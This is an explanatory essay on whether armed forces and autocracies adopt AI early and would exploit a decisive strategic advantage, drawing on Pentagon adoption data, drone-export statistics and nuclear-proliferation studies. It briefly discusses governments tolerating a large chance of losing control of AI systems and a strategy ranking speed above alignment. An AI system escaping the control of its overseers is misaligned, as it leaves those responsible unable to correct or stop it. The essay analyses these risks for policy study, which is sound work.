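# Whether militaries and authoritarian governments adopt AI first, and whether they will use the advantage it gives them

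## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) has military uses, and governments that fear one another have reasons to want them. Several writers on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should steer the technology, therefore predict that armed forces and dictatorships will adopt AI sooner than most other users. They also predict that the government that gets furthest ahead may become too strong for anyone to resist, and that it will use that strength for itself, even if this harms everyone else. People cite these predictions when they argue for keeping advanced chips from China, for supplying AI to the armed forces of democracies, and for doubting that any agreement to slow AI development would hold.

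At its strongest the argument needs no wicked rulers. An army that lets a rival get better weapons risks defeat, so its commanders cannot wait for a technology to mature. An authoritarian government (or autocracy), meaning one whose rulers voters cannot remove and whose power few courts or parliaments check, has a further use for AI at home, where it can watch and police the population with it. AI may also speed up research, including research on AI itself, so a small lead could widen. Once the lead is wide enough, the government that holds it can settle its quarrels on its own terms, and holding back would mean trusting that no rival will ever catch up. Laid out as premises, the argument makes four claims:

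1. Armed forces and authoritarian governments adopt AI early, adoption being the step at which an organisation puts a technology into regular use.
2. The advantage they get from it can be decisive: large enough that its holder can impose its will on rivals who resist with everything they have.
3. Whoever holds such an advantage will use it to gain power or to keep it.
4. Concern for broader welfare, at home or abroad, will not stop them.

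The premises can fail separately. If each had a four-in-five chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The conclusion also depends on some premises more than others. A government that adopted AI late could still overtake the rest, so early adoption matters mainly because it leaves less time to write rules. The fourth premise is narrower than it looks. A government may hold back because it cares about the people it would hurt, but also because it fears retaliation, cannot afford the war, or would have to break a law that its own officers respect. The conclusion follows only if all of these restraints fail.

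### Who has stated it

The argument's central concept comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", and asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people would gain one. He also gave reasons why a human organisation with such a lead might not use it, including aversion to risk and trouble coordinating its own members. The second premise uses a less demanding definition, under which a state could have a decisive advantage over a neighbour without being able to rule the world.

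People most often quote Vladimir Putin, who told students in September 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." They usually leave out that he also called a monopoly in anyone's hands undesirable and said Russia would share what it learned. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) takes the remark from Reuters. The heads of an autocracy and a democracy thus both believed, or wanted their listeners to believe, something close to the second premise. Neither remark is evidence that the speaker's country had adopted AI early, or of what it would do with a lead.

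*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a much fuller version of the argument and distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue opponents whose nuclear deterrent still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked their power grids and water systems all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also defeat the deterrent, perhaps by revealing where submarines hide, and would leave rivals at the holder's mercy. The paper argues that states compete because no higher authority guarantees their safety, and that they may do so without wanting to dominate. It also argues that a voluntary halt would fail because militaries "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities".

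Hendrycks and colleagues also expect officials to accept large risks. They think a government afraid of falling behind might tolerate a more than ten per cent chance of losing control of an AI system. By comparison, before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. However, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it achieves a monopoly.

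MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, widen the list of who might hold the advantage. They warn of a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task), who might run a country or a company. In the extreme, they write, almost all power could end up with one person. They also use a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. In the model, the size of an economy at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*, and the leader follows the same path as the follower, *c* units of time ahead. The ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's is then *e* to the power (*t* + *c*)*ⁿ* − *tⁿ*. With *n* = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, the ratio stays at *eᶜ*. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, it is *e* to the power 2*t* + 1, which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2, so the follower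 falls further behind even without making a mistake. This result depends on a growth rate that keeps rising, which the model assumes.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the argument in several essays. He calls sufficiently advanced AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined one nation's military owning such a system while other nations had nothing comparable, and likened the contest to a war between humans and mice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

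Amodei's view of restraint has shifted somewhat. He had earlier written that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped, and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". His tone towards China stayed hard. In a reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci singles out the phrases "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and doubts that Beijing would negotiate with people who talk that way. In November, according to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), Amodei restated his case against autocracy and denied that he wanted AI systems to govern. He reportedly wrote that even if autocrats did decide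 faster and better, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination.

These are all forecasts, and some of the forecasters have a stake in them. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Wang ran a company that sold to the military when he wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt. The comparisons to mice and swordsmen don't rest on any measurement. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter. An older essay in Just Security, written when the Pentagon had just announced that it wanted thousands of autonomous drones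 within two years, said there was little concrete proof that AI wins wars. That judgement is now several years old, but Bauschard's questions are recent, and the second premise needs an answer to them.

### A weak version and a strong one

People who repeat the argument often don't specify how much they are claiming. The weak version is that some government will use an advantage from AI to gain or keep power. One clear case is enough to confirm this, and Amodei cites the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west. The weak version is therefore close to settled, but it predicts very little because it doesn't specify which government will do this, how often or to what extent.

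The strong version of the argument is that any government with a decisive advantage would use it without limit. One counterexample is enough to refute this, provided that the government knew it had the advantage, had something to gain by using it, and stopped short of what it could have taken without unbearable losses. The last condition is needed because a government that holds back only for fear of ruin does not have a decisive advantage.

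A defender of the strong version can reply that past weapons are a poor guide, because conquest and repression have always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and machines might remove that requirement. This is a fair reply, but defenders who reject historical cases as evidence against the strong version can't use them to support it either, so they would need other evidence.

Most policy depends on a claim somewhere between the two, about how often governments with a large lead use it, how far they go and under what conditions. If the second premise is true and a lead in AI would be decisive against the whole world, one government with the lead and the will to use it could overpower the rest, and their restraint would protect nobody. If leads are modest and pass from one country to another, what governments usually do matters more than what the worst of them would do.

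### What it means to be first, and in what

A country can be the first to invent a military technology, buy it, field it or use it. Fielding means putting the technology into regular service with units that train with it, which for an armed force is the same as adopting it. Use means use against an enemy or the country's own population.

"First" can refer to inventing a technology, having the hardware to run it, or using it widely, and a state can come first in one of these senses and last in another. Companies build today's most capable AI models, so the armed forces that field them did not invent them. Amodei notes that some non-democratic countries host datacentres large enough to run frontier models but have no company that could build such a model. The essay in Just Security described armed forces that had invested in machine learning for more than a decade and still had not widely adopted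 it for fighting. It also identified the United States, a democracy, as the first country whose military deployed drones extensively.

The premise about early adoption concerns fielding. A decisive advantage requires fielding on a large scale, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others and through each user's organisation. The premise about use concerns what happens after that. A defence ministry's announcement of a contract is evidence only of buying, though people often mistake it for evidence of more. Invention gives a lasting lead only if the inventor can keep the technology from others.

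Armed forces also want AI for jobs that have little in common:

- Targeting support: software sifts drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, and proposes targets to people who decide whether to strike.
- Autonomous weapons: a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, such as a drone that finishes its attack after jamming has cut its radio link.
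- Cyber operations: AI models find flaws in software and write the code to exploit or repair them.
- Intelligence: AI models transcribe, translate, search and summarise more material than analysts could read.
- Office work: staff draft documents, schedule maintenance and manage supplies with the same kinds of tools that civilian firms use.

An army whose staff officers write memos with a chatbot has adopted AI, but it gains roughly what an insurance company would gain from the same use. This does not show that the army has autonomous weapons in service or is close to a decisive advantage. Surveillance AI, which identifies or tracks people or predicts their behaviour, is a separate category because its main users are often police forces and security services.

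### Regime type and the wish for power

To test a claim about authoritarian governments, researchers need a measure of regime type, meaning where a government stands between democracy and autocracy. Many studies in political science use the Polity scale, from a project founded by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. For each country and year, coders judge how the chief executive comes to office, how far other institutions constrain that person, and how freely people can compete and take part in politics. They use these judgements to compute a democracy score and an autocracy score, each from 0 to 10. The Polity score is the democracy score minus the autocracy score, so it ranges from −10 to +10.

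Researchers typically class countries that score +6 or above on the Polity scale as democracies, those at −6 or below as autocracies, and those in between as anocracies, Polity's term for a mixed group. In 2018 China scored −7 and Russia +4. Russia is therefore grouped with China when a researcher compares democracies with all other countries, but not when a researcher compares autocracies with all other countries, so a finding about "autocracies" can depend on which cut-off the researcher chose. The scale also does not separate personalist dictatorships, in which one leader controls appointments, policy and the armed forces, from autocracies run by a party or a junta, so researchers who care about that difference use other datasets.

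None of these measures captures what a government wants. A power-seeking actor is a person, party or government that wants control over others, as an end or as a means, and such actors exist under every regime type. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears most. He puts democracies with strong AI industries second, ahead of all the other autocracies, because the democracies have the capability and could turn it on their own citizens. AI companies come fourth. Autocrats may want nothing beyond their own borders. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state may pursue superiority purely out of fear, and an elected government can be as frightened as a dictator.

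Even if autocracies buy new weapons sooner than democracies, they may not be more willing to use them. A democracy that fully exploited a large military lead would support the third premise as much as a dictatorship that did the same. Britain and France held vast colonial empires in 1914 under elected parliaments, and Polity counts both as democracies in that year.

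## Whether armed forces adopt AI before other users

The American military was one of the main funders of AI research in the field's first decades. From the early 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, supported the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon where many of the field's founders worked. In 1983 the agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over ten years on projects such as a vehicle that would drive itself across country and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, neither of which entered service.

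The US military adopted AI early in at least one case. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, American planners used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the transport of troops and supplies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that, according to DARPA, DART alone more than repaid thirty years of spending on AI, though DARPA was judging its own investment. Some companies adopted AI earlier. In 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began using an AI program called XCON to configure customers' orders.

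Funding a technology did not guarantee that armed forces would get it first. Siri, the voice assistant Apple added to the iPhone in 2011, grew out of a DARPA project. The think tank CNAS (2020) notes that the Pentagon made AI and autonomy the focus of its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014 and released its first AI strategy in early 2019. By then the most capable systems came from companies with civilian customers. Google was sorting users' photographs by their contents in 2015, two years before the Pentagon started Maven, its system for finding objects in drone video.

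### How long the Pentagon waited for a chatbot

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, allow a more exact test. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the Pentagon's unclassified network, in June 2024. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of* lists two other early military tools, CamoGPT and AskSage. GenAI.mil, a website offering a government version of Google's Gemini, provided the first chatbot for the whole Pentagon. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports when the site launched and when it added ChatGPT.

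| Event | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force opens NIPRGPT as an experiment | June 2024 | about 1 year 6 months |
| GenAI.mil opens to the whole department, with Gemini | 9 December 2025 | 3 years 9 days |
| GenAI.mil adds ChatGPT | 31 August 2026 | 3 years 9 months |

ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil almost seven months after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the arrangement. Measuring the delay from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a little unfair, because no employer with confidential papers could sensibly have given its staff the consumer version. OpenAI began selling a version for companies, with promises about how it would handle their data, in August 2023, but GenAI.mil opened more than two years after that.

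Pentagon officials do not dispute that the department was late to adopt chatbots. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, describes the GenAI.mil effort as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world". He said employees already used chatbots in their private lives but had no clear place to find one at work and no clear rules for using it.

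Defense Department staff took up GenAI.mil quickly once it was available. In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) claims more than a million unique users in the first two months, or about a third of its workforce of three million. Staff were also under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the launch was so abrupt that at least one senior Army official wondered whether the pop-up advertising it came from hackers.

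### Why some armed forces adopt sooner than others

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, set out the most useful theory here in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory explains who adopts a military innovation, and how fast, by what adopting it requires. He defines an innovation as a new way of fighting, whether or not it involves a new machine.

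In this analysis, an innovation spreads more slowly when each unit of hardware is expensive, and when the technology has only military uses, because no civilian market then pays to develop it. Adoption is also harder when it changes what a force regards as its main job or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Old organisations and those that spend little on experiments find such changes hardest.

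Together, the two requirements give four predictions. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits spreads fast, and nobody keeps a lead for long. If it is expensive but fits existing habits, rich and established powers benefit most. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers can overtake established powers, which have more to unlearn. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few will adopt it successfully, and those who do can stay ahead for decades.

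Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to the battleship, worked out that a carrier could strike on its own as a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union understood the idea but failed to copy it despite decades of trying. Railways spread much faster than carriers because merchants as well as armies wanted them. Most of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, and Prussia gained its advantage by being the first to reorganise its army around all three.

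Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied his theory to AI cautiously, because he had built it for mature innovations and thought no military use of AI was mature yet. He argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, because it is an "enabler" that goes into many other technologies. If civilian demand drives AI, armed forces everywhere will get similar tools at similar times, and the first to adopt them will gain little. If the most important uses turn out to be purely military, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest armed forces, early adopters could keep a lead.

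Economists call technologies of this kind general-purpose technologies. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe used electricity as their main case to argue that such technologies have broad but delayed effects on armed forces, and that much of the benefit arrives indirectly, through a more productive economy. Armed forces gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. An army can still be first to some particular use of electricity, but on this account it is unlikely to be far ahead of the society that trains its engineers and builds its equipment.

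Adoption-capacity theory implies that chatbots should spread quickly, because a chatbot costs little per user, has a huge civilian market and does not change the chain of command. Chatbots did spread quickly after December 2025, but the theory does less to explain the three years before that, when the obstacles were network security, procurement and unclear rules. Horowitz designed the theory to compare armed forces with one another, whereas comparing an army with a bank or a household brings in delays that all armies share.

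### Orders to hurry

The Pentagon's leaders now want to end those delays. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy sets new timelines for development and puts the department on a wartime footing, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The strategy also directs officials to use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses, the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

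According to the strategy, moving too slowly carries greater risks than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. This judgement bears directly on the argument that fear of rivals makes governments accept danger. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment* found the same trade-off, under the heading of a "Wartime Approach", in a Navy strategy that took more than a year to write and was approved in July 2026. The Navy wants language models to run aboard warships even when an enemy has cut communications. It also plans an "AI War Council" to set priorities and approve wartime rule changes in advance. It will measure progress by the average time between capturing new data and acting on it.

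The department has put less effort into its own checks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports from the same audit that the division responsible for "responsible AI" had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the answers are consistent with the department's stated priority on speed.

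It is harder to tell whether haste has led to adoption, and the most quoted statistic is poor evidence. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch. The figure seems to come from Michael's remarks that month, in which he said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" and that the department had 80,000 AI users in December. DefenseScoop, which reported the remarks, wrote only "1.5M people use GenAI.mil" in its headline, without specifying daily use.

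Other counts make 1.5 million daily users hard to believe. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts on 22 May, 164 days after the launch. That averages about 350,000 prompts a day, so if each user typed at least one prompt, at most 350,000 people used the site on an average day. Use was growing, and a day in May was probably busier than average, but 1.5 million is more than four times 350,000. According to a Department of War notice, 1.6 million people had used the site in its first six months. If both numbers were right, more than nine in ten of those people would have had to use it every day. Michael most likely presented a cumulative total as a daily figure.

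The latest figure at least covers a stated period. A senior official said in September that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If that is accurate, most of the workforce now uses the site weekly. But the department had claimed only 1.7 million users in total at the end of August, so either the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok drew many new users or the counting method changed.

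Even an accurate daily count would be a poor measure of military power. It gives the same weight to a clerk who asks for a job description and an officer who plans an operation, and it doesn't measure whether the answers were any good. Michael said his comments about GenAI.mil referred to "the average employee", not the people fighting in the Middle East. His best example was a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. One submarine planning task was reportedly cut from 160 hours to ten minutes, which would matter more in a war, but that is only one task.

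### Why autonomous drones arrive more slowly

For AI that would change how soldiers fight, the best recent evidence points to much slower adoption. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, examines what would stop the American armed forces from adopting autonomous drones on a large scale. He draws on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, members of the Ukrainian armed forces, academics and people in the defence industry. He identifies eight bottlenecks: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight.

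Weight limits how much computing power and battery a small drone can carry, and the best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Smoke, decoys and a shortage of battlefield data are further obstacles to autonomy. Partial autonomy is already useful, however. Ukrainian drones with AI-assisted navigation still need at least one human pilot, but they reach their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. One firm sells a guidance module for $300.

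Steckler bases his account of military culture partly on his own unit. In Iraq in 2006, the Army found that pairing drones with Apache helicopters raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 it tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that could not take off quickly or fly in the weather an Apache could handle. Crews began leaving their Shadows at home, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the programme. He concludes that the military resists new methods and, once it has adopted one, is slow to admit that it has failed.

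Bureaucracy can delay even urgent military programs. Replicator, the Pentagon's 2023 plan to field thousands of drones within two years, had delivered hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. It had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' existing contracts and on a committee of the services to choose the aircraft. Most of the drones they bought were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Congress adds further delay because it controls the money and its members protect jobs in their districts. Appropriators have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a drone it has wanted to replace for more than a decade.

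Manufacturing is another source of delay. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. American manufacturers pay workers roughly ten times what Ukrainian ones do, and the United States limits Chinese components in its weapons, although China dominates the supply of parts. One exception is SpektreWorks, a firm that may have as few as fifteen employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, and American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Copying a simple weapon that already works avoids many of the usual delays.

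Testing can take longer than development. The Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to retire it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which works because the drones are cheap enough that it can accept some failures. In 2025 the Pentagon tried to save time by ordering its testing office to cut nearly 74 per cent of its staff. Steckler thinks such cuts could slow adoption, because troops avoid equipment they do not trust. In 2024, during fighting against the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

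That case belongs to what Steckler calls integration, which covers training operators, managing crowded airspace and radio frequencies, and writing doctrine on what a unit should use a new system for. Replicator's drones came with no new doctrine. Finally, oversight slows adoption. Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone's ability to decide in a second is of little use if a commander must still approve the strike.

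Steckler's cases are well chosen, but they are not a representative sample, and he does not estimate how many months each bottleneck adds. He also deliberately picked one of the hardest applications. He expects software without a physical platform to spread more easily, and nothing here contradicts that. His cases do undermine the claim that commanders cannot wait for a technology to mature, which is one step in the argument for early adoption. Commanders wait for years in peacetime and in wars that do not threaten their country's survival.

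CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* observed in 2023 that Ukrainian volunteers were fielding useful military AI in weeks, while much of the Pentagon struggled to do the same with far more time and money. Even in Ukraine, according to Steckler, senior leaders at first resisted small piloted drones as too low-tech, and Russia gained an early lead. He expects that a war with China would remove most, but not all, of the American barriers to adoption, and that by then it might be too late to find new suppliers and retrain the force.

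### What outsiders can know about China

China's armed forces may be moving faster, but there is not enough public evidence to tell. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of procurement requests published by the People's Liberation Army. According to The Decoder's summary, the requests cover AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and spreading disinformation with deepfakes. The list is about as broad as the American one. But a procurement request is even weaker evidence than a signed contract that a system is in use, because the unit may never find a supplier. Secret programmes may also not appear in public tenders.

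China publishes nothing like the GAO audit, and no serving or former Chinese officer is likely to publish a study like Steckler's. American failures are therefore easier to find than Chinese ones, which can make China look more efficient than it is. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have had no chance to watch its armed forces use AI in one. As a precedent for caution, Horowitz notes that by 2018 China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent at them.

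China makes over 80 per cent of the drones sold worldwide, and Steckler reports that it is training soldiers to corrupt opponents' data and exploit weaknesses in their algorithms. Michael believes that the United States has better chips and models but that China can build power supplies and datacentres with less local opposition. These are reasons to think that China could adopt AI quickly and on a large scale, but it is not publicly known whether it has done so.

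### Which kinds of AI come early and which come late

Armed forces tend to adopt a technology first when nobody else wants it. American missiles and other weapons have recognised targets and steered themselves in the last stage of an attack for decades, since long before today's AI. Armed forces had this technology first because civilians had no use for it. They would also be first to have models trained on classified data, which the Pentagon plans to let companies build and no private customer could authorise.

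Armed forces have usually been later than civilians to adopt technology that has a large civilian market. They got a department-wide chatbot three years after the public got chatbots, and they will probably also come later to programming tools and office software, because suppliers build for companies first and the armed forces then add their own security rules. If early adoption matters because it leaves less time to write rules, this delay is mildly good news. Legislators had seen what language models could do, and how they failed, before most soldiers had one at work.

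Analysis and planning software falls in between. A headquarters can adopt it by order, since only a few hundred people need to change how they work. The American military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyse targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Large numbers of autonomous drones require new factories and changes from hundreds of thousands of people, so any army that isn't fighting for its survival will probably adopt them late, even though they are what people usually mean by military AI.

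The pattern could change if governments started holding back civilian releases. The Decoder reports that the American government at first prevented Anthropic from releasing its Fable 5 model to the public, and that officials treat the models most capable in cyber operations as strategic assets. A state that holds back a release can get ahead of the public, though not of the company that built the model, even if its armed forces adopt AI no faster than before.

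## Whether authoritarian governments acquire new weapons sooner

China is only one country, so even complete information about its army would not settle whether autocracies in general get new weapons sooner than democracies. Political scientists have tested this by comparing many countries over several decades, and their most useful studies, on armed drones and nuclear weapons, have mixed results. Democracies had armed drones first, and other governments became more likely than democracies to buy them only after China began exporting them. Personalist dictators seem more likely than other rulers to start nuclear weapons programmes, but so few countries have started one that the size of the difference is uncertain.

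### Who had armed drones, and when

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) used the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones to study which countries seek them. Countries that faced terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and technologically advanced countries were more likely to obtain the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than anocracies, the mixed governments in the middle of the Polity scale.

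This kind of pattern can mislead anyone who compares only democracies with non-democracies. Suppose that 6 per cent of democracies, 6 per cent of autocracies and 2 per cent of anocracies had armed drone programmes. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of autocracies and anocracies would get 4 per cent for non-democracies, and might conclude that democracies were more likely than autocracies to have armed drone programmes.

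In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which democracies and non-democracies pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no statistically significant effect from 1994 to 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them.

Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020). Three owners are too few to establish a pattern, so the lack of an effect of regime type in those years is only weak evidence that democracies and autocracies were equally likely to get armed drones. But all three were democracies, which counts somewhat against the expectation that autocracies get new weapons first.

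Another 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them in those years, according to the 2020 article as reprinted in Majalla. That large ratio is based on a small number of acquisitions. If the two groups had been the same size, eight to one would mean sixteen non-democratic buyers and two democratic ones, and two more democratic purchases would have cut the ratio in half.

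### How a change in supply can look like a difference in appetite

Horowitz and his co-authors think the gap opened because of which countries were selling. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement to stop the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Members avoid exporting anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. At the time, most drones were short-range or made one-way flights, so treating them as missiles seemed natural. The rule also covered later drones that stay in the air for hours and fly home.

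From 2011 to 2019 the United States exported armed drones only to France. China is not a formal member of the agreement, though it says it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the limits. It sold armed drones to 11 of the 18 new owners, nine of which were non-democracies in the year they first acquired them.

An example shows how this could produce the statistical result. Suppose that ten democracies and ten autocracies want armed drones equally and cannot build their own. As long as nobody will sell to them, neither group gets any, and a researcher finds no effect of regime type. Then a seller supplies eight of the autocracies but only one of the democracies, because most of the democracies are allied with the seller's rival. The researcher now finds that autocracies are eight times as likely as democracies to acquire drones, although no government wants them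 more than it did before.

This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot fully separate the effect of easier supply from that of greater demand. Non-democracies also became more likely to pursue armed drones, which a government can do even if nobody will sell it any. However, easier supply would probably have increased pursuit as well, because few governments put money and effort into seeking a weapon they expect to be refused.

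China's terms may also have mattered. Under its 2015 export policy, the United States required buyers to respect international law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own populations. It could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they disobeyed. China set fewer conditions, and Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, saw it as an advantage that his country does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". Such terms benefit a government more if it plans to use drones against its own citizens. Some of the effect of Chinese supply may therefore reflect what buyers wanted the drones for.

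Rising demand may also explain the timing. In 2011, uprisings overthrew the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, which gave autocrats elsewhere new reasons to want weapons they could use at home. Chinese drones came onto the market at about the same time, so a change after 2010 could reflect higher demand, greater supply or both.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If supply caused the gap, the gap should shrink once other countries sell more freely. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 agreement to make it easier to export drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the American Predator and Reaper. Horowitz and his co-authors expected this to reduce non-democracies' lead. They also expected more sales from Turkey, which has since sold its Bayraktar TB2 to Poland as well as to Ethiopia and Turkmenistan. Those sales fit the supply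 explanation, but testing it properly would require the same year-by-year comparison for the 2020s.

### Personalist dictators and nuclear weapons

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argued that earlier studies of who seeks nuclear weapons had compared the wrong groups, because they didn't separate personalist dictators from those who answer to a party or a junta. A dictator who answers to a party or a junta can lose his job if his colleagues think a nuclear programme costs too much, while a personalist dictator has no colleagues who can remove him. Several of the earlier statistical studies had found no clear link between a country's Polity score and its nuclear ambitions, and Horowitz found none in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. For years, researchers had mostly agreed that regime type had little to do with who sought nuclear weapons.

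Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks also argued that personalist dictators have a special reason to want nuclear weapons. All rulers worry about foreign attack, but these rulers also worry about their own generals, because an army strong enough to protect the country might overthrow its leader. A nuclear programme puts this new military power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely to stage a coup, and a finished bomb discourages foreign governments from trying to remove the regime.

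Way and Weeks measured personalism by combining country specialists' answers to eight yes-or-no questions. These included whether high office depended on the leader's favour, whether he personally controlled the security forces, and whether the ruling party's top committee merely approved his decisions. On this index Stalin and Mao count as personalist dictators, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not, so a country can change category without changing its constitution.

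Way and Weeks looked at whether a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year between 1946 and 2009, and dropped countries from the data once they had the weapons. Because historians disagree about when programmes began, Way and Weeks ran each analysis on two sets of dates, one by Sonali Singh and Way and the other by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. The table gives the main numbers from Way and Weeks's January 2012 draft, which may differ slightly from those in the published article.

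| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years in which personalist dictatorships pursued nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years in which all other governments did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Ratio of the odds, from those percentages | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Ratio of the odds in a model with controls | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

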